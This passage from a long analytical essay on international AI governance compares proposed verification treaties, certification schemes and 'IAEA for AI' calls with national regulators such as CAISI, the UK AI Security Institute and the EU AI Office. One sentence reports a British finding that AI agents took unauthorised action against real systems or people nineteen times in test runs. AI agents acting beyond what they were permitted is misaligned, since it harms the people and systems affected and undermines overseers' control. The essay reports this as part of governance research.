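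| US–China dialogue | Each government | Each government | The two governments | Whatever each side chooses to share | Each side decides what to announce | An incident channel, but no independent staff |

### Where powerful states steered, opposed or stayed out

The United States voted against the UN panel, sent an adviser to the Dialogue, stayed out of WAICO and declined to back the second safety report. It has cooperated more willingly where it has a leading role or deals directly with its main rival. China has supported the UN panel, asked it to focus on capacity-building, and set up WAICO, which it hosts. Neither country seems to have ordered an international expert to change a finding, although such an order might never become public.

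There was probably little need for one. The UN panel and the safety report are the most independent of these bodies, and neither can require a government or company to do anything. National governments still do the work with more practical consequences, such as testing models before release or dealing with an incident between the two leading countries. These expert bodies are probably independent largely because they have no power over anyone.

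The American vote counts against a simple version of this view. If a powerless body is harmless, the United States had no reason to oppose the panel publicly and end up almost alone. Its delegate's reasons suggest it was worried about what the panel might lead to. A government that expects advice to turn into rules may prefer to object early, while the body is still weak.

However, the United States put very little effort into its opposition. It asked for a vote, gave a speech and lost. It applied far more pressure to the postal union and the trade court, where decisions were already affecting American companies. It may have cared a great deal about AI but very little about this particular panel, and assessing the low-salience claim requires separating the two. The fact that 135 leaders mentioned AI shows that the subject is important to governments, but not that any of them would make a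 sacrifice to control a report.

Another, more favourable explanation for the panel's freedom is that the richer countries that insisted on keeping governments out of it wanted assessments that others would believe. They had no obvious reason to protect the panel from their own influence if they thought its reports would be worthless. The panel's lack of power made that choice easier. If the panel started to publish findings about named companies or asked for access to unreleased models, the response would help show which explanation matters more, because governments that valued its credibility would then have to defend it at some risk to their own interests.

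These bodies are too young to show whether governments will reduce their autonomy once their work starts to matter. AI was already a prominent issue when governments created them, and so far governments have mostly limited what the bodies may do rather than what their experts may say. Governments will soon have chances to restrict them further. The General Assembly has to decide whether the Dialogue continues after May 2027, the panel will need more money from its donors, and the terms of all forty panel members end on 11 February 2029.

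## How proposed AI verification agencies divide power with the United States and China

No existing AI body can enter a data centre, but several researchers, heads of government and company executives have proposed one that could. Most of them compare it to the IAEA, which gives a rough idea of what such a body would do but little idea of who would control it. Control would depend on who appoints its head, who funds it, who can block its decisions, whom it can inspect, where it gets its information, and what happens after a violation. The draft treaty that covers these questions in the most detail would give the United States and China nearly all of the control.

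### A treaty run by two governments

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, and think AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. The halt they propose could last for decades.

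The proposed treaty would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and would require approval for runs above 10^22. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would cover runs of a size that companies have already completed. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared and monitored facility.

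An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget, approve surprise inspections and appoint the Director-General of a technical body that does the daily work. Both governments would have to agree before the Council could do anything new, and either government alone could veto a decision by the technical body. The two would also pay the whole regular budget.

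The Director-General serves four years and may serve one more term. If a dismissal counts as a new decision, neither government can dismiss the Director-General without the other's agreement. But either can refuse a second term, so a first-term Director-General has reason to avoid offending either government, which is difficult if they want opposite things. A single longer term would remove that problem, and neither government would lose much.

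Other countries get much less power. Training runs between the two limits need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector who are physically present, and either can refuse. A Brazilian laboratory would therefore need permission from the United States and China, but Brazil could not block training runs in either country. The Council must also agree unanimously before anyone can sell chipmaking equipment across a border. Scher and colleagues say that their Council is modeled on the nuclear agency's Board of Governors, but that Board has 35 seats and no vetoes, so a Security Council with only two permanent members and no others would be a closer comparison.

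They argue that this arrangement is realistic because no AI agreement can work without the United States and China, and because a small Council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. Other powerful states could join the Council later, and the Council could invite selected countries to take part in its debates without a vote.

Stone's bargain depends on giving weaker states substantial formal control over ordinary decisions, but this treaty gives them almost none. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join because they will come to fear superintelligence, want the security and AI access that members get, or want to avoid sanctions. If countries do join for these reasons, that would support the realist view that weak states will join a body they can't influence when the alternative is worse.

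The technical body has one real power of its own. If waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General can immediately change the computing limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of banned research. The change lasts thirty days unless the Council extends it. This could matter a great deal if someone discovered a way to train a powerful model with much less computing power. It is unclear whether either government could use its general veto to cancel the change sooner.

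Members must give the technical body a register of their chip clusters within 120 days and update it every 90 days. They must give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and the technical body must approve the move. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared chips. The United States and China also keep verifying each other independently, and the technical body passes them what it learns about declared training runs. The two countries therefore don't have to trust the body much. This makes the treaty easier for them to accept, but it also makes the body less important to them than to everyone else.

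Taiwan is an especially difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an existing nuclear arrangement, under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan through an agreement that also includes the United States. This precedent is encouraging, but it concerns a few facilities of modest importance to Beijing, while inspectors in Taiwan's chip factories would be counting the most valuable component in the system.

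### Certifying countries or inspecting companies

Other designs depend less on votes and more on markets. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries. It would check whether a government enforces minimum safety standards on its own companies, but would not license companies or individual AI projects. The proposal is modeled partly on the aviation agency ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force.

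Governments would apply the penalties themselves. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and they could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Who appoints the organisation's head or pays its staff matters less than at an inspectorate, because a certificate's value depends on the markets that require it, and a country with a very large market therefore has influence over the scheme even without a veto.

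This design is less intrusive for powerful states because auditors can learn a lot about a regulator without seeing a company's models. It also covers only civilian AI. Both features would make it easier for the United States and China to join, but they also leave out some of what their rivals would most want to know.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered the broader question of what jobs an international body might do. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI and academic specialists in international institutions. They described four models. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement about risks and benefits, much as the UN's scientific panel now tries to do. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and help governments apply them. A Frontier AI Collaborative would help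 poorer countries get access to advanced AI, and an AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to make the technology safer.

Of the institutions Ho and colleagues discuss, only the Governance Organization might check whether anyone keeps the rules. They say its main difficulties would be persuading states to take part, keeping up with fast-changing risks and staying within a sensible scope. They also expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very hard. They discuss functions and precedents more than votes and appointments, so the Organization could be anything from a group of allies to a body with inspectors in both the United States and China.

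The other three models also depend on powerful states and companies. The Safety Project would need access to advanced AI models, which developers could withhold. The Collaborative would have to acquire or build systems that are also useful for weapons, so the governments of the countries where those systems originate would probably want a say in who gets them.

Ho and colleagues tentatively suggest that sharing AI could also be a reward for accepting inspection. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman had a similar exchange in mind in 2021, when he described a hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency. He modelled it on the IAEA's mix of promotion and control, and wanted it to coordinate governments and enforce a few global red lines. Mark Robinson also argued for an international AI agency in *International Affairs* in 2025.

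Such an exchange works best with countries that lack the technology. Kenya might well accept inspections in return for computing power and trained engineers. The United States and China already have both, so they would need a different reason to let inspectors in. The only obvious one is that each wants to see what the other is doing.

### The calls for an "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI proposed an agency of this kind in May 2023. An international authority would require audits of superintelligent systems, inspect them, test them against safety standards and restrict their use (Quartz, *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI*). Systems below some level of capability would be exempt. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world might need "something like the IAEA" (Japan Today, *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs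 AI regulation*, 2026).

In October 2026, Sam Altman presented an international AI agency to his employees as one of three possible endings to the AI race. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported his remarks. In another ending, a single company gets so far ahead that it can shut down everyone else's chips. In the third, the leading laboratories merge into one organisation. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026), Altman called the single-company outcome terrible and seemed to favour the agency, which would audit the most powerful systems before release and control the world's use of computing power.

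The talk was internal, and OpenAI has not adopted a position, but it plans to choose which path to support within a year. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) adds that the original report relied on two people familiar with the meeting, and that Altman also told staff OpenAI couldn't afford to fall behind its competitors in the meantime. His support is therefore real, but so far it has not required OpenAI to give anything up. None of these accounts identifies who would govern the agency, and a company can't decide that anyway.

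OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also working on a private body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch around the end of 2026. Huxiu reports that its founders disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. According to Infobae, Meta and Nvidia oppose the body, arguing that it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors.

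The strongest government support for international oversight of AI has come from countries that don't lead in developing it. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland issued a statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

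The statement calls for companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It also calls on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But such a body could enable verification without employing its own inspectors, and the statement doesn't specify the thresholds, who would decide that a model had crossed one, or what the assembled states could then do.

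Two months later, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). By the end of the summit he had softened the request, telling reporters he was calling on members to begin discussions on such a framework (FinanzNachrichten, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

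UA.News reported that his framework would include agreed methods of testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of the most advanced models. It would not necessarily include an inspectorate. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, wanted the framework to help each country build its own ways of assessing risk. Gill said that rich countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. For many UN members, independent oversight would mean having someone in their own country who can test a model, and they may care more about that than about inspections in California.

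Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the idea and persuade the United States, which opposed a global regulatory body at the Security Council in September. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Council that countries should develop their own expertise and cooperate by sharing good practice (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, sounded more welcoming and called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, but that is still far from agreeing to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

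### Replacing inspectors' choices with measurements

A powerful state has good reasons to fear an inspector who can go anywhere. The inspector might choose to visit a military site, pass commercial secrets to a rival or interpret an ambiguous finding against the state. Technical verification could reduce these fears by replacing some of the inspector's choices with measurements that both sides have agreed in advance.

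Chip records are the simplest example. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. If a country's register listed 40,000 chips at a site and inspectors counted 39,000, there might be an innocent explanation, but nobody would have to trust the director's political judgement to know that 1,000 chips were missing.

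A monitoring device might also be able to tell whether chips are training a new model or running a finished one, without copying the model or its data, because the two tasks place different demands on hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, identifies six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If a state secretly defeated one method, the others could still catch it.

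These measures would narrow the inspectors' discretion but could also give the inspectorate more autonomy. A director who must send inspectors to every declared site twice a year can't quietly leave out an awkward one. Anticipated control would also become more difficult, because a director can easily soften the wording of a report but would have to falsify a chip count, which the United States and China could both check.

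The host state gains too, because it knows in advance what inspectors will see. The draft superintelligence treaty lets the technical body's staff examine training code and data under supervision, but forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices away. It also specifies how to count operations when a chip uses low-precision arithmetic, to prevent later disputes.

Baker and colleagues warn that engineers still have to build and stress-test many of the verification technologies they describe. Scher and colleagues think that chip security features strong enough to resist a capable government are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would need continual physical access to the chips, so an early agreement would have to begin with the kind of inspection that powerful states like least.

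Whoever designs the monitoring devices would also gain influence. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in one of its products. Nvidia denied there were any, but the suspicion has a precedent, since American intelligence once hid listening equipment in the UN inspectors' devices in Iraq. The two countries could design the devices together, and each could take apart a random sample before installation. That would help, but it would require much cooperation before the agreement had produced any trust.

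Some decisions would still need human judgement, and the most important is where to set the limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, in about four years a run of 10^22 operations would achieve what takes 10^24 today. A limit that was cautious when governments signed would become meaningless unless somebody kept lowering it, and each reduction would hurt companies in powerful countries. This is why their treaty also bans some research into better methods.

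Exceptions also need judgement. The treaty allows larger runs for medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing if the Director-General considers them safe. The technical body can pause a run that shows "worrisome" abilities. People have to decide whether an ability is worrying enough to stop a run, because sensors that count its operations can't measure that.

Sensors on declared chips also cannot find undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Somebody therefore has to decide which suspicious buildings to inspect, often with incomplete information from one country about another.

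Technical verification would make most of the inspectorate's work routine, but the few decisions a president would care about most would still require judgment. Stone expects powerful states to intervene in decisions like these. So the United States and China could be more willing to accept an inspectorate with better instruments, but it might not be much more independent when one of them is under suspicion.

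### A suspected training run in a powerful state

Suppose the draft treaty is in force, and American satellites detect unusual heat and electricity use at a converted factory that China has not declared. Analysts in Washington estimate that it contains 5,000 H100 chips, worth over $150 million. The case would work the same way if Chinese satellites had found an undeclared factory in Nevada.

The first problem is that inspectors would have little time to act. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 such chips would need two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, but 5,000 would need only about two and a third days. Inspectors are therefore very unlikely to stop the first violation. At best, they could discover it afterwards and help prevent the next one.

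The United States takes its evidence to the technical body, though it might withhold some to protect its sources. Staff check the register and find no entry for the factory. China answers that the building houses computers for weather forecasting. This is no defense under the treaty, which prohibits any undeclared cluster above the size limit, whatever it is computing, so the technical body only has to establish how many chips are inside.

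Under the proposed treaty, the Executive Council must approve surprise inspections, and new Council decisions require consensus. If an approval counts as such a decision, China can block an inspection by voting against it. China can also veto decisions by the technical body. The inspectorate would therefore be fairly strong for factories in Brazil but much weaker for factories in China or the United States.

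The drafters could reverse this rule, as the OPCW's treaty does, so that a surprise inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. Under an AI treaty, an inspection could go ahead unless both the United States and China object, so either could send inspectors into the other's territory. Each might then use inspections to harass the other, though annual limits could restrict this. But a country could still refuse to let inspectors in, and the OPCW's members have never used their treaty's surprise inspections.

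Even without access to the site, the Director-General could still tell every member that China had not declared it and had refused a visit. But this statement might need protection from the veto, because China could argue that publishing it was a decision of the technical body. Negotiators who want an independent body should therefore press hard for a sentence exempting factual reports from the veto.

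If China still refuses, the conflict moves outside the technical body. The treaty has a process for settling disputes and then allows "protective actions". Scher and colleagues expect these to start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions and possibly go on to efforts to disrupt the work. Because disruption would be frightening between two countries with nuclear weapons, the United States would be more likely to stop complying with the agreement itself. China's fear of that would probably be the best protection against cheating.

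The same factory would cause different problems under the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues. Their organisation would check whether China's regulator has adequate rules and applies them, and would not normally look for a single training run. If a private company had hidden the chips, the regulator could punish the company and China could keep its certificate. If the government had built the site for its armed forces, the scheme might not cover the site.

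If the project were civilian and the Chinese government knew about it, the organisation could withdraw China's certificate, and other members would then have to ban many Chinese goods made with the help of AI. If the factory were in Nevada, they would have to stop importing software from American companies that their hospitals, banks and ministries depend on. Governments would hesitate in both cases, because either ban would hurt their own economies far more than a ban on goods from a small country.

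| | Draft treaty | Certification of countries |
|---|---|---|
| What the body has to establish | Whether the factory holds more chips than the limit | Whether the national regulator enforces the rules |
| How the suspected state can protect itself | Veto the visit, or simply refuse entry | Blame a company, or claim the site is military |
| Who can still act | The other Council member | Any government willing to restrict trade |
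| What makes the penalty unattractive | It could end the agreement or start a conflict | It hurts the countries that impose it |
| If the factory were in a small country | The two powers could approve a visit together | A trade ban would be cheap and frightening |

China has less control over the penalty under certification because it can block the Executive Council but can't veto another country's import rules. A group of governments could start with a narrow ban, perhaps on AI products from the company involved, and see how Beijing responded. President Macron suggested something similar in a video message at Bridgetown, saying that countries should require agreement with certain AI security principles for market access, FinanzNachrichten reported.

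If the factory really does forecast the weather, China might benefit from an inspectorate that the United States didn't control. American officials could dismiss a Chinese denial, but would find it harder to dismiss inspectors who had counted the machines, especially if those inspectors had earlier reported things that embarrassed Beijing. An innocent state therefore has some reason to let independent inspectors in, although it may also have secrets in the building that have nothing to do with AI.

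### Arguments against copying the nuclear agency

When OpenAI made its proposal in 2023, Quartz questioned the IAEA's own record, citing North Korea, which expelled inspectors and left the agency, and budget cuts that had made inspections harder. A more basic problem is that states with nuclear weapons have to accept almost no inspections. An AI agency built on the same plan would exempt the countries already building dangerous systems and monitor those that might build them later.

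Akash Wasil traces the IAEA's origins in a 2024 *Lawfare* essay, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953 and it opened in 1957, but the treaty that obliges most countries to accept its inspections took effect only in 1970. By then five countries had tested nuclear weapons and exempted themselves from that obligation. A similar timeline would be slow for AI, since developers release new models every few months.

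Unlike bomb-grade uranium, which has few other uses, the chips that train a dangerous model can also run a bank's customer service. Once a model exists, someone can copy it onto a drive and carry it out of the building, so an inspector could account for every chip and still not know where the model had gone.

Supporters of verification can answer part of this. Advanced chips are in some ways easier to track than uranium was in 1957, because they are expensive, large numbers of them use a lot of electricity, and very few factories make them. The objection about copying is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues in effect accept it when they argue that governments must stop anyone from training dangerous models, because controls on finished models would have to be much more invasive. They also don't try to recall models that developers have already published.

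An AI agency wouldn't have to copy the nuclear exemption. The United States and Russia, for example, let inspectors into their chemical weapons plants. But both had already decided to give up those weapons, whereas neither the United States nor China wants to give up AI.

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) object more generally to seeking a new agency. In *Global AI governance*, they argue that competition between states, dysfunctional international institutions and disagreement about priorities make an ambitious new body unlikely. They would strengthen the existing institutions that deal with AI and coordinate them better. This approach has some practical advantages, since these institutions already have members, staff and budgets, and a dispute in one needn't stop work in the others. A powerful state would also have to attack several bodies instead of one to end international oversight.

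The argument by Roberts and colleagues is weakest on verification. Coordinating the current bodies would not give any of them the right to count chips or enter a data centre, and to grant that right, a government would have to concede roughly as much as it would to a new agency. But Roberts and colleagues seem to me to have the better case on standards, scientific assessment and help for poorer countries, since none of that work needs inspectors.

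The civil rights group AlgorithmWatch raised a different objection to the Norwegian–Finnish call. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said negotiating a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wants the European Union and the American government to enforce existing laws and hold developers liable. Governments could do this while they negotiate, so his objection counts against an agency only if the talks become an excuse for delay. Enforcing existing laws also can't reassure the United States about a secret project in China, or China about one in the United States.

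The governments behind the Norwegian–Finnish call may have to begin without the United States or China. They have some leverage, since the Netherlands is among them and Dutch companies supply essential machines to the world's chip factories. The European Commission can also influence access to one of the world's largest markets. These governments could agree on common tests and refuse to admit models that fail them, without permission from Washington or Beijing. But this would not let them examine models that a company or an army uses only in its own country.

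The United States and China might do better to inspect each other's AI facilities directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the treaties that limited their nuclear missiles. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty involved hundreds of site visits in its first few years. The treaties used no international secretariat, so neither government had to wonder whom the inspectors worked for. Each side knew it would lose its own access if it shut the other out. Inspections of AI could start with a few of the largest data centres on each side. Other countries would then depend on whatever the two governments chose to tell them.

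## How international bodies differ from national regulators

An international AI agency would differ from a national drug regulator because international bodies oversee the same states that created them, fund them, choose their heads and can leave them. A drug regulator can keep a medicine off the market until its maker shows that it is safe, and the maker has no vote in the agency.

| | National regulator | International body |
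|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A national law that binds firms whether or not they agree | A treaty or resolution that usually binds only the states that accept it |
| Coercion | Fines, product bans and loss of licences | Reports and referrals; governments decide on any penalty |
| Funding | Taxes, or fees that firms must pay by law | Mostly dues and gifts from the states it oversees |
| Courts | Can enforce the regulator's orders or overturn them | Usually have a role only if the state has accepted one |
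| Number of principals | One government, whose branches may disagree | From two governments to nearly 200 |
| Exit by the regulated | A firm can leave, but it loses its customers in the country | A state can leave and put its territory out of reach |
| Access to information | Can demand records and often search premises | Depends on what states declare, allow or pass on |
| Who can dismiss the head | A president, minister or legislature, sometimes only for misconduct | Usually a vote of the member states |

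A firm can lobby against a regulator's order but has no legal power to veto it. If the firm ignores the order, the regulator can ask a court to enforce it, with the help of the police if necessary. The firm can also ask a court to overturn the order, which protects it from a regulator acting on a grudge. States rarely face similar enforcement by international bodies. Weapons inspectors in Iraq, for example, could go anywhere in the 1990s only because Iraq had just lost a war.

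National regulators can take money from those they regulate with less risk to their independence than international bodies can. Company fees pay for nearly half of the US Food and Drug Administration's budget, but a drug company can't withhold its fee when it dislikes a decision, whereas the United States can and does withhold its dues from the UN.

An international body also loses more authority when a member state leaves than a national regulator does when a company moves abroad. A company that moves its headquarters out of a country must still obey that country's laws to keep selling there. If the United States left an international AI inspectorate, the inspectors would lose their legal right to enter any American data centre.

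International officials can be harder to dismiss than national regulators. The United States needed two-thirds of the votes cast to remove José Bustani as head of the chemical weapons agency, while an American president can now dismiss the heads of most federal agencies alone. The director of an international AI inspectorate could therefore have a more secure job than a national regulator but still have far less power over the people being inspected.

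### Why governments give up control over regulators

National governments choose how much independence their regulators get, and they can take it back. The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone explained in the 1990s that governments grant independence because elected politicians have trouble making promises that people believe. A promise that suits them today may not suit them before the next election.

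Suppose a company must spend €100 million to build a power station that then costs €10 million a year to run. The government promises to allow prices that bring in €25 million a year, enough to repay the investment in about seven years. Once the station exists, the government could please voters by cutting prices until the company's revenue is only €12 million a year. The company would keep the station running, because that still covers its running costs. Investors can foresee this, so they never build the station.

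Majone's solution is to let someone else set the price, such as a regulator with a fixed term whom ministers can't instruct. He compares this official to a trustee rather than an ordinary agent, who should do what the principal wants. A trustee is useful because they will sometimes refuse. Central banks are the best-known example. If politicians set interest rates, they would be tempted to cut them before elections, and people who expected this would raise prices in advance.

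Governments face a similar problem with AI. They may promise to treat all developers alike, but then be tempted to go easy on one that supplies the army or to punish one that has criticised the president. An independent regulator would make that promise easier to believe. Hawkins and colleagues make much the same argument about the credibility of international bodies.

Whoever delegates power to a regulator can usually take it back. Parliament can repeal the law that protects the regulator, and investors know this. The protection lasts only while the government thinks breaking its promise of independence is worse than keeping it.

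### Influence from the regulated industry

A regulator that is safe from politicians may still give in to the firms it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, an outcome now called regulatory capture. He reasoned that each firm has more at stake than each customer. For example, a rule that lets five firms add one dollar a year to the bills of 100 million customers is worth $20 million a year to each firm. Each firm can easily afford lobbyists to defend the rule, while few customers would spend an afternoon fighting over a dollar.

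Firms also have the information regulators need, and often the jobs that officials want next. Both matter a great deal in AI, where developers hold most of the evidence about their own models. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after a dispute with the US government, the company promised federal evaluators early access to its models, staff to work alongside them and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing. Good testing needs all of this, but evaluators who rely on a company for access, staff and computing power could lose that support if they annoy it.

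Regulatory capture is hard to prove, and Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that scholars diagnose it too readily. A regulator who agrees with an industry may simply think the industry is right. Similarly, an international body that sides with a powerful member state may honestly agree with it or may be acting in anticipation of its control, and the two are hard to tell apart.

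In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers mostly got the rules they wanted when voters weren't paying attention. Politicians left this technical subject to people who understood it, most of whom worked in business. Managers lost much of this advantage when the public became interested, because politicians could then win votes by opposing them.

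Low public attention affects national regulators and international bodies differently. The powerful states that might interfere with an international body are usually also the states it oversees, so when its work is too dull to interest them, it is free from both political interference and pressure from those it oversees. With a national regulator, politicians may lose interest in a dull subject, but the firms it oversees don't, because their profits depend on it. The regulator may therefore be free from political interference but face industry pressure alone.

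High attention doesn't guarantee tough regulation either. AI companies' accidents alarmed many Americans in 2026, but the government's main response that autumn was a voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and risk reviews. By December they had agreed to hire the auditors before the end of the year and wanted an oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Culpepper would expect business to lose influence in these conditions, but public attention only gives politicians a reason to act against business, and they can decide that other reasons matter more.

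### How American regulators lost their protection

For 90 years, Congress could create federal agencies whose leaders the president could dismiss only for a specific cause, usually inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. These agencies regulated competition, labour relations, energy markets and many other areas.

In February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that brought independent agencies under White House supervision. It required them to submit important draft rules to the White House for review and to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. It also let the White House budget office adjust their spending. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates.

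Trump also dismissed dozens of officials whom the law protected, including Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission. She sued, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision that had protected the commission's members.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him and he can dismiss them at will. The Court counted the commission's powers to write binding rules, judge cases and sue companies as executive. The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution doesn't mention dismissal, that independent agencies date back to 1887, and that the ruling would cause chaos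 for courts and agencies.

The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it prevented Trump from immediately removing Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors. The Congressional Research Service describes the ruling as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling that the administration hadn't given Cook a chance to argue her case. Texas Standard reports that the vote was 5–4 and that Cook stays in office while the litigation continues.

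The Court relied on history rather than economics, but Majone's argument may help explain why the central bank still has strong defenders. Financial markets would react within minutes if a president took control of interest rates, while the effect of taking control of the Federal Trade Commission might not be measurable for years.

The ruling makes it much harder to create an independent American AI regulator. The Court said that an agency uses executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, which an AI regulator would need to do. If Congress gave the regulator power to block a dangerous model, the president could probably fire its leaders at will. The leaders of a body that only gave advice might keep more protection from being fired, but developers could ignore that advice.

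Congress could still limit the president in other ways. It could require several of an agency's members to be present before the agency acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. Senators could also refuse to confirm the president's nominees. The Congressional Research Service warns that rules like these could make an agency slow or unable to act, which would be a serious drawback for an agency overseeing AI.

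Weingast and Moran argued that Congress quietly controlled the Federal Trade Commission. Even before 2026, the agency's formal protection from the president didn't make it free from politicians.

### The American and British AI institutes

The US government's testing institute for AI has never had legal protection. The Biden administration set it up inside the Commerce Department to test models for dangers. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mandate. Its new job was to concentrate on demonstrable security risks, examine foreign models and be the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, which makes it partly an advocate for the companies it tests.

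CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the department hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent standards agency, became acting head (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing its research, and still had no permanent director. According to two anonymous former government officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

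Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the American centre's budget of $10 million a year, and it has kept publishing. In July 2026 it reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people nineteen times during ten of its test runs (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

The British institute has little more legal protection than the American one. It is part of a government department, so ministers can change its name, budget and priorities. It also needs developers' consent to test their models. It has more freedom to work mainly because successive British governments have wanted a well-funded testing institute. A future government could withdraw that support without having to repeal a law.

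Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that the abilities to build, check and stop advanced AI belong to different groups, with nothing connecting them. Similarly, Schwab and colleagues found that in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings.

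### The European Commission's AI Office

Of the twenty jurisdictions in that study, only the European Union legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, oversees this requirement under the EU's AI Act.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is more. A company with sales of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The Commission can also demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the provider to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine a provider that refuses.

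The European Commission resembles a national regulator in several respects. EU law binds companies directly, and courts can enforce the Commission's decisions or overturn them. The Commission's money comes from an EU budget that member states set years in advance. No single government can veto a fine, and EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government.

But the AI Office isn't an independent agency. The 27 commissioners, one from each member state, are collectively responsible for its important decisions, as well as for trade, industry and relations with Washington. They can reassign the official who runs the AI Office, and the European Parliament can dismiss all the commissioners by a two-thirds vote.

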